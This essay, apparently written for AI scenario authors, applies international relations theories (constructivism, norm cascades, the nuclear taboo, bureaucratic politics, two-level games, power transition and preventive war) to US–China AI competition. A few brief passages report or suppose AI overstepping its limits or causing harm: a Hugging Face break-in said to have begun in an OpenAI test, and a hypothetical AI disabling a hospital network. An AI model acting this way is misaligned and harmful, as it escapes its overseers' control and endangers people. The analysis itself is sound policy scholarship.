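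The deliberate route needs a government that faces a problem its old view of itself cannot handle, and that can bear the consequences of changing. His example is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. The country lost its consensus on the Leninist idea that capitalist and socialist states must clash, and its leaders then examined how their own conduct had kept the conflict going. Next, they took unilateral steps large enough to be hard to dismiss, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan and lopsided arms cuts. Finally, the other side has to reward such steps, or the government that took them will look like a sucker and stop.

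Realists can also help explain this case. Wendt himself lists the Soviet Union's failure to keep up with the West economically and militarily among the main causes, as a realist would. The change was also reversible, as later relations between Moscow and Washington show. An author who borrows from the case should include the economic pressure along with the new ideas.

Wendt's account is about how two states see each other, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink study how a single norm spreads among many states. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), they define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divide its life cycle into three stages.

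In the first stage, people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to accept a new rule, usually through some organisation. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross. If enough states accept the rule, it reaches a tipping point. In the second stage, the norm cascade, governments adopt the rule even without pressure at home, because they want to win approval abroad, to belong, or to think well of themselves. In the third stage, governments take the rule for granted and stop debating it.

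Women's suffrage spread much faster in the second stage than in the first. Twenty states adopted it in the 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink report that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have accepted a norm. Which states accept it also matters, because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain critical states. Many norms never tip. For example, a powerful temperance campaign failed to reach a critical mass, although many of its organisers also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage.

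### The nuclear taboo as a test case

Realists would least expect norms to matter in security, so the fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is a good test of whether they do. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) calls the usual explanation, deterrence, "either wrong or incomplete". She argues that a normative prohibition also developed, and acknowledges that luck played a part.

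Deterrence explains well enough why the United States and the Soviet Union did not bomb each other. It explains less well why American leaders held back in wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's later book examines four occasions when they considered using the bomb: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. They used it only against Japan. The records from Korea are especially useful because they show leaders resenting the restraint. In March 1953, President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that somehow the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was constraining them.

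Deterrence is one of several rival explanations. As Tannenwald acknowledged in 2005, realists would expect any tradition of non-use to serve the most powerful nuclear states, and rationalists could call it a sensible convention about a weapon nobody can defend against. In Korea and Vietnam, American leaders also had to consider what Moscow or Beijing might do, and whether there were worthwhile targets. Tannenwald's own explanation includes power too. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, she attributes the taboo to anti-nuclear movements, states without the bomb and the United Nations, along with the eventual stalemate between the superpowers.

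Survey experiments cast doubt on the strength of the nuclear taboo, at least among the American public. In "Atomic Aversion" (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they preferred a nuclear or a conventional strike to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria. Fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. In "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran" (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a war in which a nuclear attack on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent approved of the attack when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about as many approved when it would kill two million.

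Survey respondents don't have to order a nuclear strike, so these results don't refute a claim about presidents. But they make it hard to believe that most Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable. The restraint may depend on a fairly small number of officials and officers, or on what those people expect other governments to say. In the second case, the taboo deters leaders from using the bomb without changing what they want. A scenario author who borrows the nuclear taboo for AI has to choose between these versions, because a taboo that works through reputation could fail once a government stopped caring about its reputation.

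### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

Several writers apply Wendt's reasoning to AI and argue that calling the contest a race helps make it one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018). They distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric, of an actual race and of somebody winning it, and warned that the rhetoric could encourage haste and make dialogue harder even if no race was under way. They relied on reasoning and examples and did not measure an effect. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a race to decisive advantage misdescribes what is happening and could become self-fulfilling.

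The most detailed evidence is in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of how American companies used this story. Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing, warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than thirty times. These companies resemble the groups in Wendt's account that gain from having an enemy. But the history is not an independent check on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, because it draws largely on a paper that its author wrote with him and others.

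A self-fulfilling prophecy has several links, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. Companies tell officials that China is racing. Transformer documents this thoroughly.
2. Officials believe it and act on it. Axios reporters found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior staff came back to China. But the Biden administration used the race to justify withholding chips, and Trump's advisers used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible, so the story alone did not determine the policy.
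3. Chinese leaders respond by racing harder. The evidence here is thin. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American plan, about a race for global dominance, made life harder for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.
4. Americans take the response as proof that they were right. This is plausible, but Transformer has little on it.

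The main reply is that the contest is real whatever anyone calls it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research. They expect a small lead would then grow until whoever held it could disarm everybody else. If that is right, governments would have a reason to race even if everyone stopped calling it a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't rule this out, and in a passage the paper quotes, he calls it "plausible" that AI could at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

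Both sides can be partly right. Wendt accepted that states compete but denied that anarchy alone makes them do so, and a habit of competing is real once states have it. For a scenario, the disagreement that matters is whether Beijing would compete less if Washington talked differently. The two governments set up a regular AI dialogue in 2026, which suggests that describing AI as a race does not prevent talks, although it may limit what they achieve.

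### The calls to pace development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic the same month, warning that AI could kill all humans.

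These people have platforms and an audience, so they could be norm entrepreneurs in the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's model. They may instead be executives with fixed aims who have noticed a shared danger or want to slow their competitors. At this stage, the two can look identical.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for evidence of norms in how people justify themselves. The United States felt obliged to explain why it kept land mines in Korea, which is evidence that it recognised a norm against them. Mark Zuckerberg's response to the calls is a weak sign of the same kind. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary but pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump felt no need to justify himself and, the Associated Press reported, vowed never to "stifle" AI.

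The following would suggest that no norm is forming:

- A company that has promised restraint speeds up when a rival overtakes it, and its peers treat this as normal business. Brundage's finding that three leading companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if others do is a warning here.
- The people calling for a slower pace support only rules that would preserve their own lead.
- Several years pass without either the American or the Chinese government adopting the standard. Both are critical states for AI. The ban on land mines spread without the United States, but a limit on frontier AI that sixty countries without frontier laboratories accepted would limit very little.

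The content of the norm is another reason for doubt. Finnemore and Sikkink report claims that clear, specific norms are more effective than vague ones, and that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread well across countries, especially when the act leads directly to the injury. Campaigners against land mines could show a picture of a child who had lost a leg. "Pace the frontier" is vague about how slow is slow enough, and the harm it is meant to prevent is disputed and mostly in the future. A rule that no machine may decide to launch a nuclear weapon is a much better candidate by these criteria.

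### A rule for scenario authors

A scenario may let a government's aims change only if the author names who changes them, by what route, and over what time. The following passage shows why:

> In 2029 an AI system disables a hospital network for a week, and hundreds of patients die. The United States and China realise that their race was a mistake. In 2030 they give up the pursuit of superintelligence.

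The author names nobody who changes either government's mind. Shock is the only cause given, and the change takes a year. The simplest fix is to drop the claim that the governments' aims change. The author then needs to include inspectors and penalties, and the passage becomes an ordinary treaty branch of the scenario.

To keep the change of aims, the author has to write a longer scenario. In it, hospital engineers and AI researchers in both countries agree on a common standard after the accident, and by 2032 their professional associations expel members who break it. Several governments make the standard law. In 2035 a new leadership in Beijing, under economic strain and no longer convinced that it needs superintelligence, closes its largest project and invites foreign scientists to watch. Washington responds by relaxing chip controls and closing a project of its own. In 2041 the money for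 inspections runs out, and neither government restarts its project.

This version may still be unlikely, but a reader can now argue with it and might doubt that Washington would reward Beijing, or that engineers have that much influence. The final sentence distinguishes changed aims from good enforcement. The change also takes twelve years instead of one, so a scenario set that ends in 2035 cannot include it.

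Twelve years is a guess, but constructivists offer little to replace it with. Gorbachev transformed Soviet policy in about five years, while women's suffrage took more than eighty to reach its tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars have not explained why norms tip or how to tell in advance when they will. Wendt complains that constructivists have spent too much effort on what identities are and too little on how they come about. Realists and institutionalists can't date their predictions either, but an author who holds aims fixed does not have to choose a year for them to change. A policy that works only if Beijing changes its aims by 2035 depends on a date that no theory provides. An author can test for this by writing the same change twice, once early and once late, and checking whether the policy does well in both.

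## Deciding who acts: whole states, or agencies, legislatures and firms

Asking whether a state's aims can change assumes that the state has aims. A government consists of many people who want different things, and most scenario sets obscure this with phrases like "China decides" or "Washington refuses". Sullivan and Feldman, who built eight worlds from three either-or questions, are unusually open about this simplification. They concede that China may lack a coherent national plan and that its institutions may act differently from one another, but they assume that "at the system level" China will still come close to either racing or not racing.

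### What one actor per country buys and hides

Treating China as a single actor keeps the set of worlds small. Suppose instead that three Chinese institutions, say the leading laboratories, the planning ministries and the army, could each race or not race. That would allow 2³ = 8 Chinese patterns, and the set would grow from 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds to 2 × 2 × 8 = 32. Sullivan and Feldman want the American government to have a plan ready for every world, which is feasible for eight but probably not for 32. The extra detail would also make no difference to some questions, such as how to secure an American data centre, which needs the same protection whichever Chinese agency wants to break in.

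Treating China as a single actor hides the reasons for what it does. If laboratories race for profit and prestige while ministries subsidise factory robots, their combined activity might look like a national race even though nobody ordered one. Washington could then threaten or reassure Beijing without much effect on the laboratories. Sullivan and Feldman expect a sudden switch to racing after an American breakthrough, but even that would require somebody to take money, chips and engineers from people using them for something else.

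Sullivan and Feldman give a less simplified account of their own country. They point out that the US government neither owns the leading American laboratories nor decides what they build, that many laboratories care more about superintelligence than about safe deployment, and that some would like to do their largest training runs abroad. The contrast partly reflects a real difference, since Beijing can direct investment in ways that Washington can't. But Sullivan also worked in the White House and saw its internal disagreements first-hand. If a set of scenarios shows such disagreements in only one government, that country will look hesitant and its rival purposeful, whether or not they are.

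### One decision, three explanations

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) is the classic treatment of this problem. It compares foreign policy to a chess game that we watch on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The moves might come from one player with a plan, as we naturally assume, from several organisations that each move their own pieces by routine, or from a group of players who bargain over every move. Allison explained the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 in all three ways. The same exercise works for the still hypothetical decision of whether the United States should sign a limit on training runs, meaning a ceiling on the computing power used to train any one AI model.

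In the rational policy model, the government is a single decision-maker with one set of goals, and it picks the option whose consequences it likes best. The United States would choose between signing and complying, signing and cheating, and refusing to sign. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier, it signs and complies if it thinks China is at least two-thirds likely to comply. In this model, American policy changes only when the payoffs or the odds change, for example because inspections improve.

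In the organisational process model, the government is a loose collection of large organisations, and its leaders mostly choose among things these organisations already know how to do. An organisation's recent behaviour is the best predictor of what it will do next. Allison retells an exchange in which Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, asked the head of the navy what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. The admiral picked up the Manual of Navy Regulations, waved it in McNamara's face and shouted that it was all in there.

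An analyst using this model would look at the agencies that would draft and enforce the training limit. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports, so it would probably propose counting chips. Arms control officials would start from the wording of nuclear treaties. The ceiling might well be 10²⁶ operations, simply because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used that number as its reporting threshold. If no agency has staff who could inspect a Chinese data centre, the president will hear that nobody can verify the limit, and may refuse it for that reason.

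In the bureaucratic politics model, the people at the top of these organisations bargain with one another, and the result may be one that none of them wanted. Their positions depend partly on their jobs, an idea Allison made famous with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". Suppose the Pentagon will accept the limit only if it exempts military projects, the Commerce Secretary only if companies can finish the runs they have planned, and the president's political advisers only if it starts after the next election. The president needs the support of all of them and accepts every condition, so the United States signs a treaty that restricts almost nothing for years. An analyst in Beijing who used the rational policy model would look for a strategy behind the weak treaty, and might well conclude that the Americans had never meant to comply.

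### The trouble with bureaucratic politics

That story would have worked just as well if the United States had refused to sign, because we could then have said that the Pentagon won. The standard criticism of the bureaucratic politics model is that it can explain any outcome afterwards but predicts very little beforehand. Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, reports one version of this criticism, which is that Allison allows an official's position to depend on national, organisational, domestic political and personal interests, so nobody can tell in advance when the official's job will determine that position. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, add that the model contains so many assumptions and variables that it is almost impossible to work out what any one of them contributes.

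They also doubt that presidents need to bargain with people they appointed and can dismiss. Hoyt argues that even Allison's own case fits the model badly, because Kennedy missed much of the debate among his advisers, ruled out several options himself and then told the others what he had decided. Bendor and Hammond cite a study by Wilfrid Kohl, who found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly when the president and his closest aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it. Kohl's finding is more useful than the original model, because a scenario's author can often say in advance which issues a leader will care about.

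They also point out that officials can disagree because they have different goals or different beliefs, and that the two kinds of disagreement tend to end differently. People with different goals bargain, while people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it first try to persuade each other. Two officials who both want to avoid a catastrophe may quarrel over a training limit only because one expects superintelligence in three years and the other in thirty. A striking new test result might settle that quarrel, but giving each of them an exemption would not.

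An author who uses the bureaucratic politics model can make its predictions easier to prove wrong, and so more informative, by writing down beforehand who takes part, what each person wants and who can block what.

### Two-level games

Putnam's model in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) requires less information than Allison's. It describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which each leader negotiates with foreign counterparts at one table and with groups at home at another. The scenario's author has to know only which agreements the people at home would accept. Putnam calls this range the win-set, and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

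Suppose the strictness of a training limit is measured from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a complete halt), and the leaders of countries A and B both want 45. Country A's legislators, who must ratify an agreement, would accept anything from 20 to 50. Country B's agencies, which must carry it out, would accept anything from 40 to 70.

| What A's ratifiers accept | What B's agencies accept | Possible deals |
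|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 | 40 to 70 | 40 to 50 |
| 20 to 42 | 40 to 70 | 40 to 42 |
| 20 to 35 | 40 to 70 | None |

In the first row, the leaders can agree on 45, the deal they both want. In the last row, both still want 45, but a faction in A has gained enough votes to block anything above 35, so there is no deal. An analyst who treated A and B as single actors would see two governments that agreed but failed to sign, and would probably suspect one of them of lying.

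The middle row shows why a narrow win-set can also be a strength. A's negotiators can truthfully say they could never get 45 accepted at home, so B has to come down to 42 or less. During the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would need 67 senators' votes. But the advantage goes to the faction that wanted a weak limit. A leader who wanted 45 is worse off, and if the faction asks for a little too much, the result is the last row. The other side also has reason to be suspicious, because complaining about domestic constraints is a natural opening move in any tough negotiation.

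Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains from cheating, from involuntary defection, in which a leader cannot deliver what they promised. Inspectors and penalties address only voluntary defection. If country A's leader has a 60 per cent chance of getting a deal through at home, country B's leader has a 70 per cent chance, and the two are independent, the probability that both succeed is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, however good the inspections are.

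Ratification in Putnam's sense is any domestic process that an agreement needs to get through, and it does not require a vote or a democracy. His examples include the Japanese military's special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Chinese agencies that control chips and laboratories could therefore be ratifiers too.

Foreign pressure can also help one side of a domestic argument. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let oil prices rise. Putnam found that in each government a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners demanded, and that American officials sometimes asked their counterparts to press them harder. But pressure can backfire, as the complaint at the Shanghai conference about American talk of a race suggests. An author who has Washington demand a training limit should consider who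 in Beijing would welcome the demand.

### How AI rules get made in Beijing and Washington

China's AI regulations appear to be the work of many actors rather than a unified state. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, traced their origins in "China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made" (2023) and a sequel the next year. Party leaders set the direction, but scholars, journalists, companies and rival agencies influenced the content. After a magazine exposed how delivery apps pushed riders to hurry, regulators added protections for workers to the rules on recommendation algorithms. The technology company Tencent helped popularise "deep synthesis" as a milder name for deepfakes, and the term became the title of a regulation.

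China loosened its rules on generative AI between the draft and the final version. The internet regulator alone issued the draft in April 2023. It required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. Seven bodies, including the main economic planning commission, issued the final version in July. That version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. This supports Sullivan and Feldman's concession more than their assumption. But these rules cover consumer products, and Xi Jinping would presumably take a much closer interest in a limit on China's most powerful systems. If Kohl's finding applies, the agencies would then have less room to shape the policy.

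Disagreement in Washington over chip sales to China has led to several reversals. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and in July the administration reversed that decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had planned to discuss sales of the newer Blackwell chips with Xi that October, until advisers including Secretary of State Marco Rubio talked him out of it. In December he approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The Senate had passed a defence bill with a clause that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first, but it was dropped in negotiations with the House.

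The rational policy model can explain some of the timing, since Washington may have been trading chips for the rare earth minerals that Beijing had begun to withhold, but it hardly explains the argument between Trump and his advisers. Much of that dispute is about beliefs over what chip sales will do. One camp thinks they will keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and the other thinks they will help those companies catch up. A scenario in which the United States keeps strict controls until 2030 assumes that the second camp wins every year. If its chance of winning is 80 per cent each year, its chance of winning four years running is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

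Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A scenario set that treats the United States as one actor would record the accord as a change in American policy, when it is closer to an agreement between a government and six companies, any of which could leave. If Washington promised Beijing a training limit on the same basis, Beijing would have to trust the companies as well as the president. A binding limit would need a law or a treaty, and so the consent of Congress.

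### Are the laboratories actors in their own right?

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, think companies should take part in international AI governance. In "The AI Power Paradox" (2023), they argue that a few firms control the technology and understand it better than governments do, so rules that leave them out will fail. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, so he had an interest in the conclusion. "The Real Stakes of the AI Race", in Foreign Affairs, predicts that technology companies will behave somewhat like middle powers, building AI outside the great-power rivalry where they can. For example, some American laboratories want to train their models abroad.

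Realists reply that a company exists on some state's territory and by that state's permission. Stephen Walt's "Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order" (2021) makes this kind of case against an earlier essay by Bremmer. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad authority over industry for national defence. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that Washington might expand its use of the act if China were racing towards superintelligence.

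Realists are right that the state would win a direct confrontation with an AI company, at least in China. In the United States, the outcome depends on which part of the state acts. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. A government would also find it harder to run a laboratory than to seize it, because the best researchers could resign.

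Whether a scenario needs to include a company as an actor depends more on the speed of events than on whether the company or its government would win a dispute. The company needs to appear if it could do something important that its government would not have chosen, before the government could stop it. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download meets this test, because a government that seizes the company the next day can't recall the copies. The July break-in at Hugging Face also meets it, since the break-in began in one of OpenAI's own tests and no government ordered it. Building a giant data centre fails the test because it takes years, which gives officials time to refuse a permit. In slower cases like this, the author can treat the company as one of Putnam's domestic groups that can widen or narrow a win-set.

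### When the simple model is good enough

Hoyt suggests that bureaucratic politics is worth analysing only when a group makes the decision, its members disagree, and none of them can settle it alone. Together with Kohl's finding about attention and Putnam's about ratification, Hoyt's conditions give a workable rule. An author can treat a state as one actor when its leader can settle the matter alone, is paying attention to it, and does not depend on people who might refuse to carry out the decision. Otherwise the author should name the people who can block the decision and state what they would accept.

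A scenario can usually treat a state as a single actor when its president is responding in the first hour of a suspected attack. The same is roughly true of the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, although their armed forces would still have to turn it into procedures. The assumption fails for a training limit in the United States because of Congress and the companies. It might hold for one in China if Xi cared about the issue enough, but outsiders often can't tell which issues have his attention. It fails more often for long programmes than for single moves, because leaders get distracted and eventually leave office.

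By this rule, Sullivan and Feldman's assumption about China does little harm when they ask how well to guard American laboratories against a racing rival, but more when they ask whether a deal would last. They discuss mutual restraint with China in only two of their eight worlds, so an author could keep their simple axis and work out win-sets for those two.

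## Stating what a United States lead is expected to do

After working out who acts in Washington and Beijing, an author still has to decide what happens when one country gets ahead. Most of the American scenario sets include a future in which the United States leads in AI. Some of these futures are peaceful and others end in war, even when the lead is about the same, because the theories behind them differ on what a lead does. Hegemonic stability theory predicts that a dominant state will bring order, while power transition theory and related theories predict danger when relative strength changes, as it does when one country gets ahead.

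### Why a leader might bring order

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger started this line of thought in *The World in Depression* (1973). He believed the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilized the world economy. Before 1914, Britain had bought goods that other countries could sell nowhere else, lent abroad in bad years and supplied cash in a panic. By 1929 Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was unwilling to take over, although it had the means. Countries benefit from such services whether or not they help to pay for them, so Kindleberger concluded that one large country has to provide them.

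Robert Gilpin described a less generous leader in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). It supplies security and open markets because it profits from them, and it writes the rules to suit itself. But leadership is expensive, and the leader's technology gradually spreads to its rivals. Eventually the rules no longer match the distribution of power, and Gilpin thought states had usually settled this mismatch by war.

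Duncan Snidal's "The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory" (1985) questions whether other states benefit from a single leader and whether cooperation requires one. A leader can often shut others out of what it provides, or force them to pay for it, so it may exploit them rather than serve them. Cooperation can also outlast the leader's dominance. Suppose that watching for dangerous AI agents costs 10 units a year. If the United States gains 12 from this, it will pay the whole bill. If its gain falls to 6 while China's rises to 6, neither would pay alone, but they could split the bill equally and each come out 1 ahead. They would first need an agreement, which could be difficult to reach.

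Snidal's point about shutting others out matters a good deal for AI. A published warning about a software flaw helps everyone who reads it, but a provider can switch off access to an advanced model.

### Why a lead might bring war

A. F. K. Organski, who introduced power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958), agreed that a large lead keeps the peace. He thought the danger came from a rising state that dislikes the existing order and is close to matching the leader. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler found that the strongest powers fought each other only when one was overtaking another, and that war followed in only about half of those few cases. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, partly because it had few quarrels with the order Britain had built.

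A rising state has a reason not to attack, because it will be stronger if it waits. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland therefore expects the declining state to strike while it still has a good chance of winning. In 1914 Germany had the best army in Europe, but its leaders feared that within a few years Russia would be too strong to beat. Copeland's theory doesn't apply to a state that is already hopelessly weak, although he thinks that in a world of two great powers, rough equality with its rival can be enough for a declining state to attack.

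Balance-of-power theorists such as Waltz expect instead that other states will arm and combine against any leader because they can't be sure how it will use its strength. No military alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War. Waltz replied that his theory could predict that a new balance would form but not when, which makes the prediction hard to disprove.

The four theories can be compared only if the author says which way the lead is moving.

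| Theory | The US lead is wide and steady | The US lead shrinks | The US lead grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic stability | Order, if Washington pays for it | Order weakens, unless others share the cost | Order strengthens |
| Power transition (Organski) | Peace | War becomes likelier if China is dissatisfied and near parity | Danger recedes |
| Preventive war (Copeland) | Little reason to attack | Washington has a motive to strike | Beijing has a motive to strike |
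| Balance of power | Others combine against the United States | Less pressure to combine | More pressure to combine |

Organski and Copeland both think a shrinking lead is dangerous, though they expect different countries to start a war. They disagree most about a growing lead, which occurs in many of the scenarios American authors hope for.

### Which theory each scenario uses

The first of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 relies mainly on hegemonic stability theory. Anthropic says that engagement with China on AI safety is most likely to succeed when the United States keeps a large lead. In the scenario, this lead attracts more partners to the United States, which strengthens the lead by enlarging the market for American AI and the coalition that sets its norms. Balance-of-power theorists would expect the reverse. Anthropic also calls a neck-and-neck race destabilising, as Organski might,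 but because it thinks close competition would make companies rush their releases and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

The American lead in this scenario is 12 to 24 months and still growing. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A Chinese leader who believed those figures might fear, much as Germany's leaders did in 1914, that their country's position would weaken the longer it waited. Anthropic expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression, but does not discuss what China might do while the advantage is still growing.

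The claim about engagement is more convincing for some agreements than for others. A country that is far ahead can slow down and still lead, and it can offer things such as chips. But the country behind has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it there, as the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan suggests. A large lead might help the two governments exchange safety practices, but it might also make a cap on development harder to agree on. The two governments also set up their regular dialogue on AI in 2026 without the United States having as large a lead as Anthropic wants. In May, Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead.

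Pavel and colleagues use both theories, in separate scenarios. In The New '90s, AI is better at finding weaknesses in software than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of AI development. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in applying it. They compare this American lead to the 1990s and to Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution. The scenario is peaceful partly because they assume that America's adversaries have become too weak to challenge it. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, a growing American lead instead provokes China, which fears that its economy will be strangled and that the regime will lose control.

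The two scenarios could be stages of the same story. In The New '90s, China can no longer do anything about the United States lead. To reach that point, the United States would have to pass through a period in which China could see the lead growing and still act, as it can in the other scenario. An author who wants to end in The New '90s should describe that period.

Pavel and colleagues support the war scenario with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. In both cases much stronger countries attacked a state without nuclear weapons. These precedents fit an American attack on a weaker rival's AI programme better than a Chinese attack on the leader, for which Pearl Harbor is the closer analogy.

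Sullivan and Feldman include the most doubts about the leader in their own scenarios. In World Two, where the United States alone reaches superintelligence and copying is hard, they think Washington could more comfortably slow down to let safety work catch up. They also expect many other countries to become uneasy about so much power in one place, which is a mild form of the balance-of-power expectation. In World Four, copying is easy, so the American advantage is brief. Washington could use it to strengthen its own and its allies' defences, or to stop others from reaching the frontier. Washington faces a similar choice about blocking its rivals in World One. Copeland would predict that a leader that expects its lead to shrink will block a rival before it can catch up.

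### When a war now beats a weaker position later

Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) sets out the standard logic of preventive war. In a simple version, two states bargain over something they can divide, such as influence in a region. A state that holds all of it gets a payoff of 1 per round.

One of the states expects to decline. It would win a war with probability 0.6 now, but only 0.3 later. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1 per round. The result of a war is permanent, so attacking now gives the state an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in every round.

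If it stays at peace, the most its rival can offer today is everything, which is worth 1. From the next round on, the rival needs to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Let w again be the weight a state gives to the next round relative to this one. War pays if

0.5/(1 − w) > 1 + 0.2w/(1 − w), which is the same as w > 0.625.

For example, when w is 0.9, war is worth 5 in total and peace 2.8. When w is 0.5, war is worth 1 and peace 1.2.

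The smaller the decline, the larger w must be for war to yield more than peace. If the later probability of winning is 0.5 instead of 0.3, peace yields 0.4 in each later round, and w must exceed 0.83. If there is no decline, no w below 1 is enough.

War wastes resources, so both states would prefer a deal in which the rising state promised the declining one 0.5 in every round. But the rising state would have no reason to keep this promise once it was stronger, and under anarchy nobody could force it to. The declining state may therefore attack even if it wants only safety.

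A high w made governments keep agreements in the earlier model of treaties, but here it makes them fight, because they care about all the later rounds in which they would be weak. So an author can't make a scenario peaceful just by giving both countries far-sighted leaders.

### What the model leaves out

Nuclear weapons are the biggest omission. If the cost of war rises from 0.1 to 0.6 per round, attacking is worth nothing to the declining state, however much weight it puts on the future. Nuclear retaliation would raise the cost far higher. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a greater risk of escalation. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if it is weaker in every other way. Despite its enormous economy and arsenal, the United States has been unable to make North Korea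 give up its nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AGI to give only limited leverage over a country like China.

A scenario in which China responds to an American lead with force therefore has to involve something short of all-out war, such as sabotage, a cyberattack or a move against Taiwan. Such an attack would harm the attacker less but may also achieve less, whereas the model assumes that victory stops the attacker's decline. If the decline happens anyway, the attacker gets 0.5 in the first round and 0.2 afterwards, which is always worse than the 1 and then 0.2 it would get by bargaining.

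The model also assumes that both states know who is ahead and how the lead will affect them. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is only an even chance that the American lead will weaken them, and that otherwise they will stay as strong as they are. Peace is then worth 0.35 on average in each later round, halfway between 0.2 and 0.5. The required w rises from 0.625 to 0.77, so doubt gives them a reason to wait. But a government can also overestimate its rival's lead, or its own chance of winning today, and start a war that an accurate estimate would have prevented.

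### Would anyone go to war over AGI?

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China has a reason to attack before the United States gets there. The threat of sabotage proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on the same reasoning. An author who rejects the assumptions can leave the war out of a scenario, but also loses the main reason for the race.

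Governments may not believe in a decisive advantage until it is too late to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would lower the risk of preventive war but could also make them careless about losing control of AI. The paper also suggests that a state probably could not reliably eliminate a rival's AI programme, and probably would not go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. A government might risk war, it suggests, if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and it cites the United States' willingness to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

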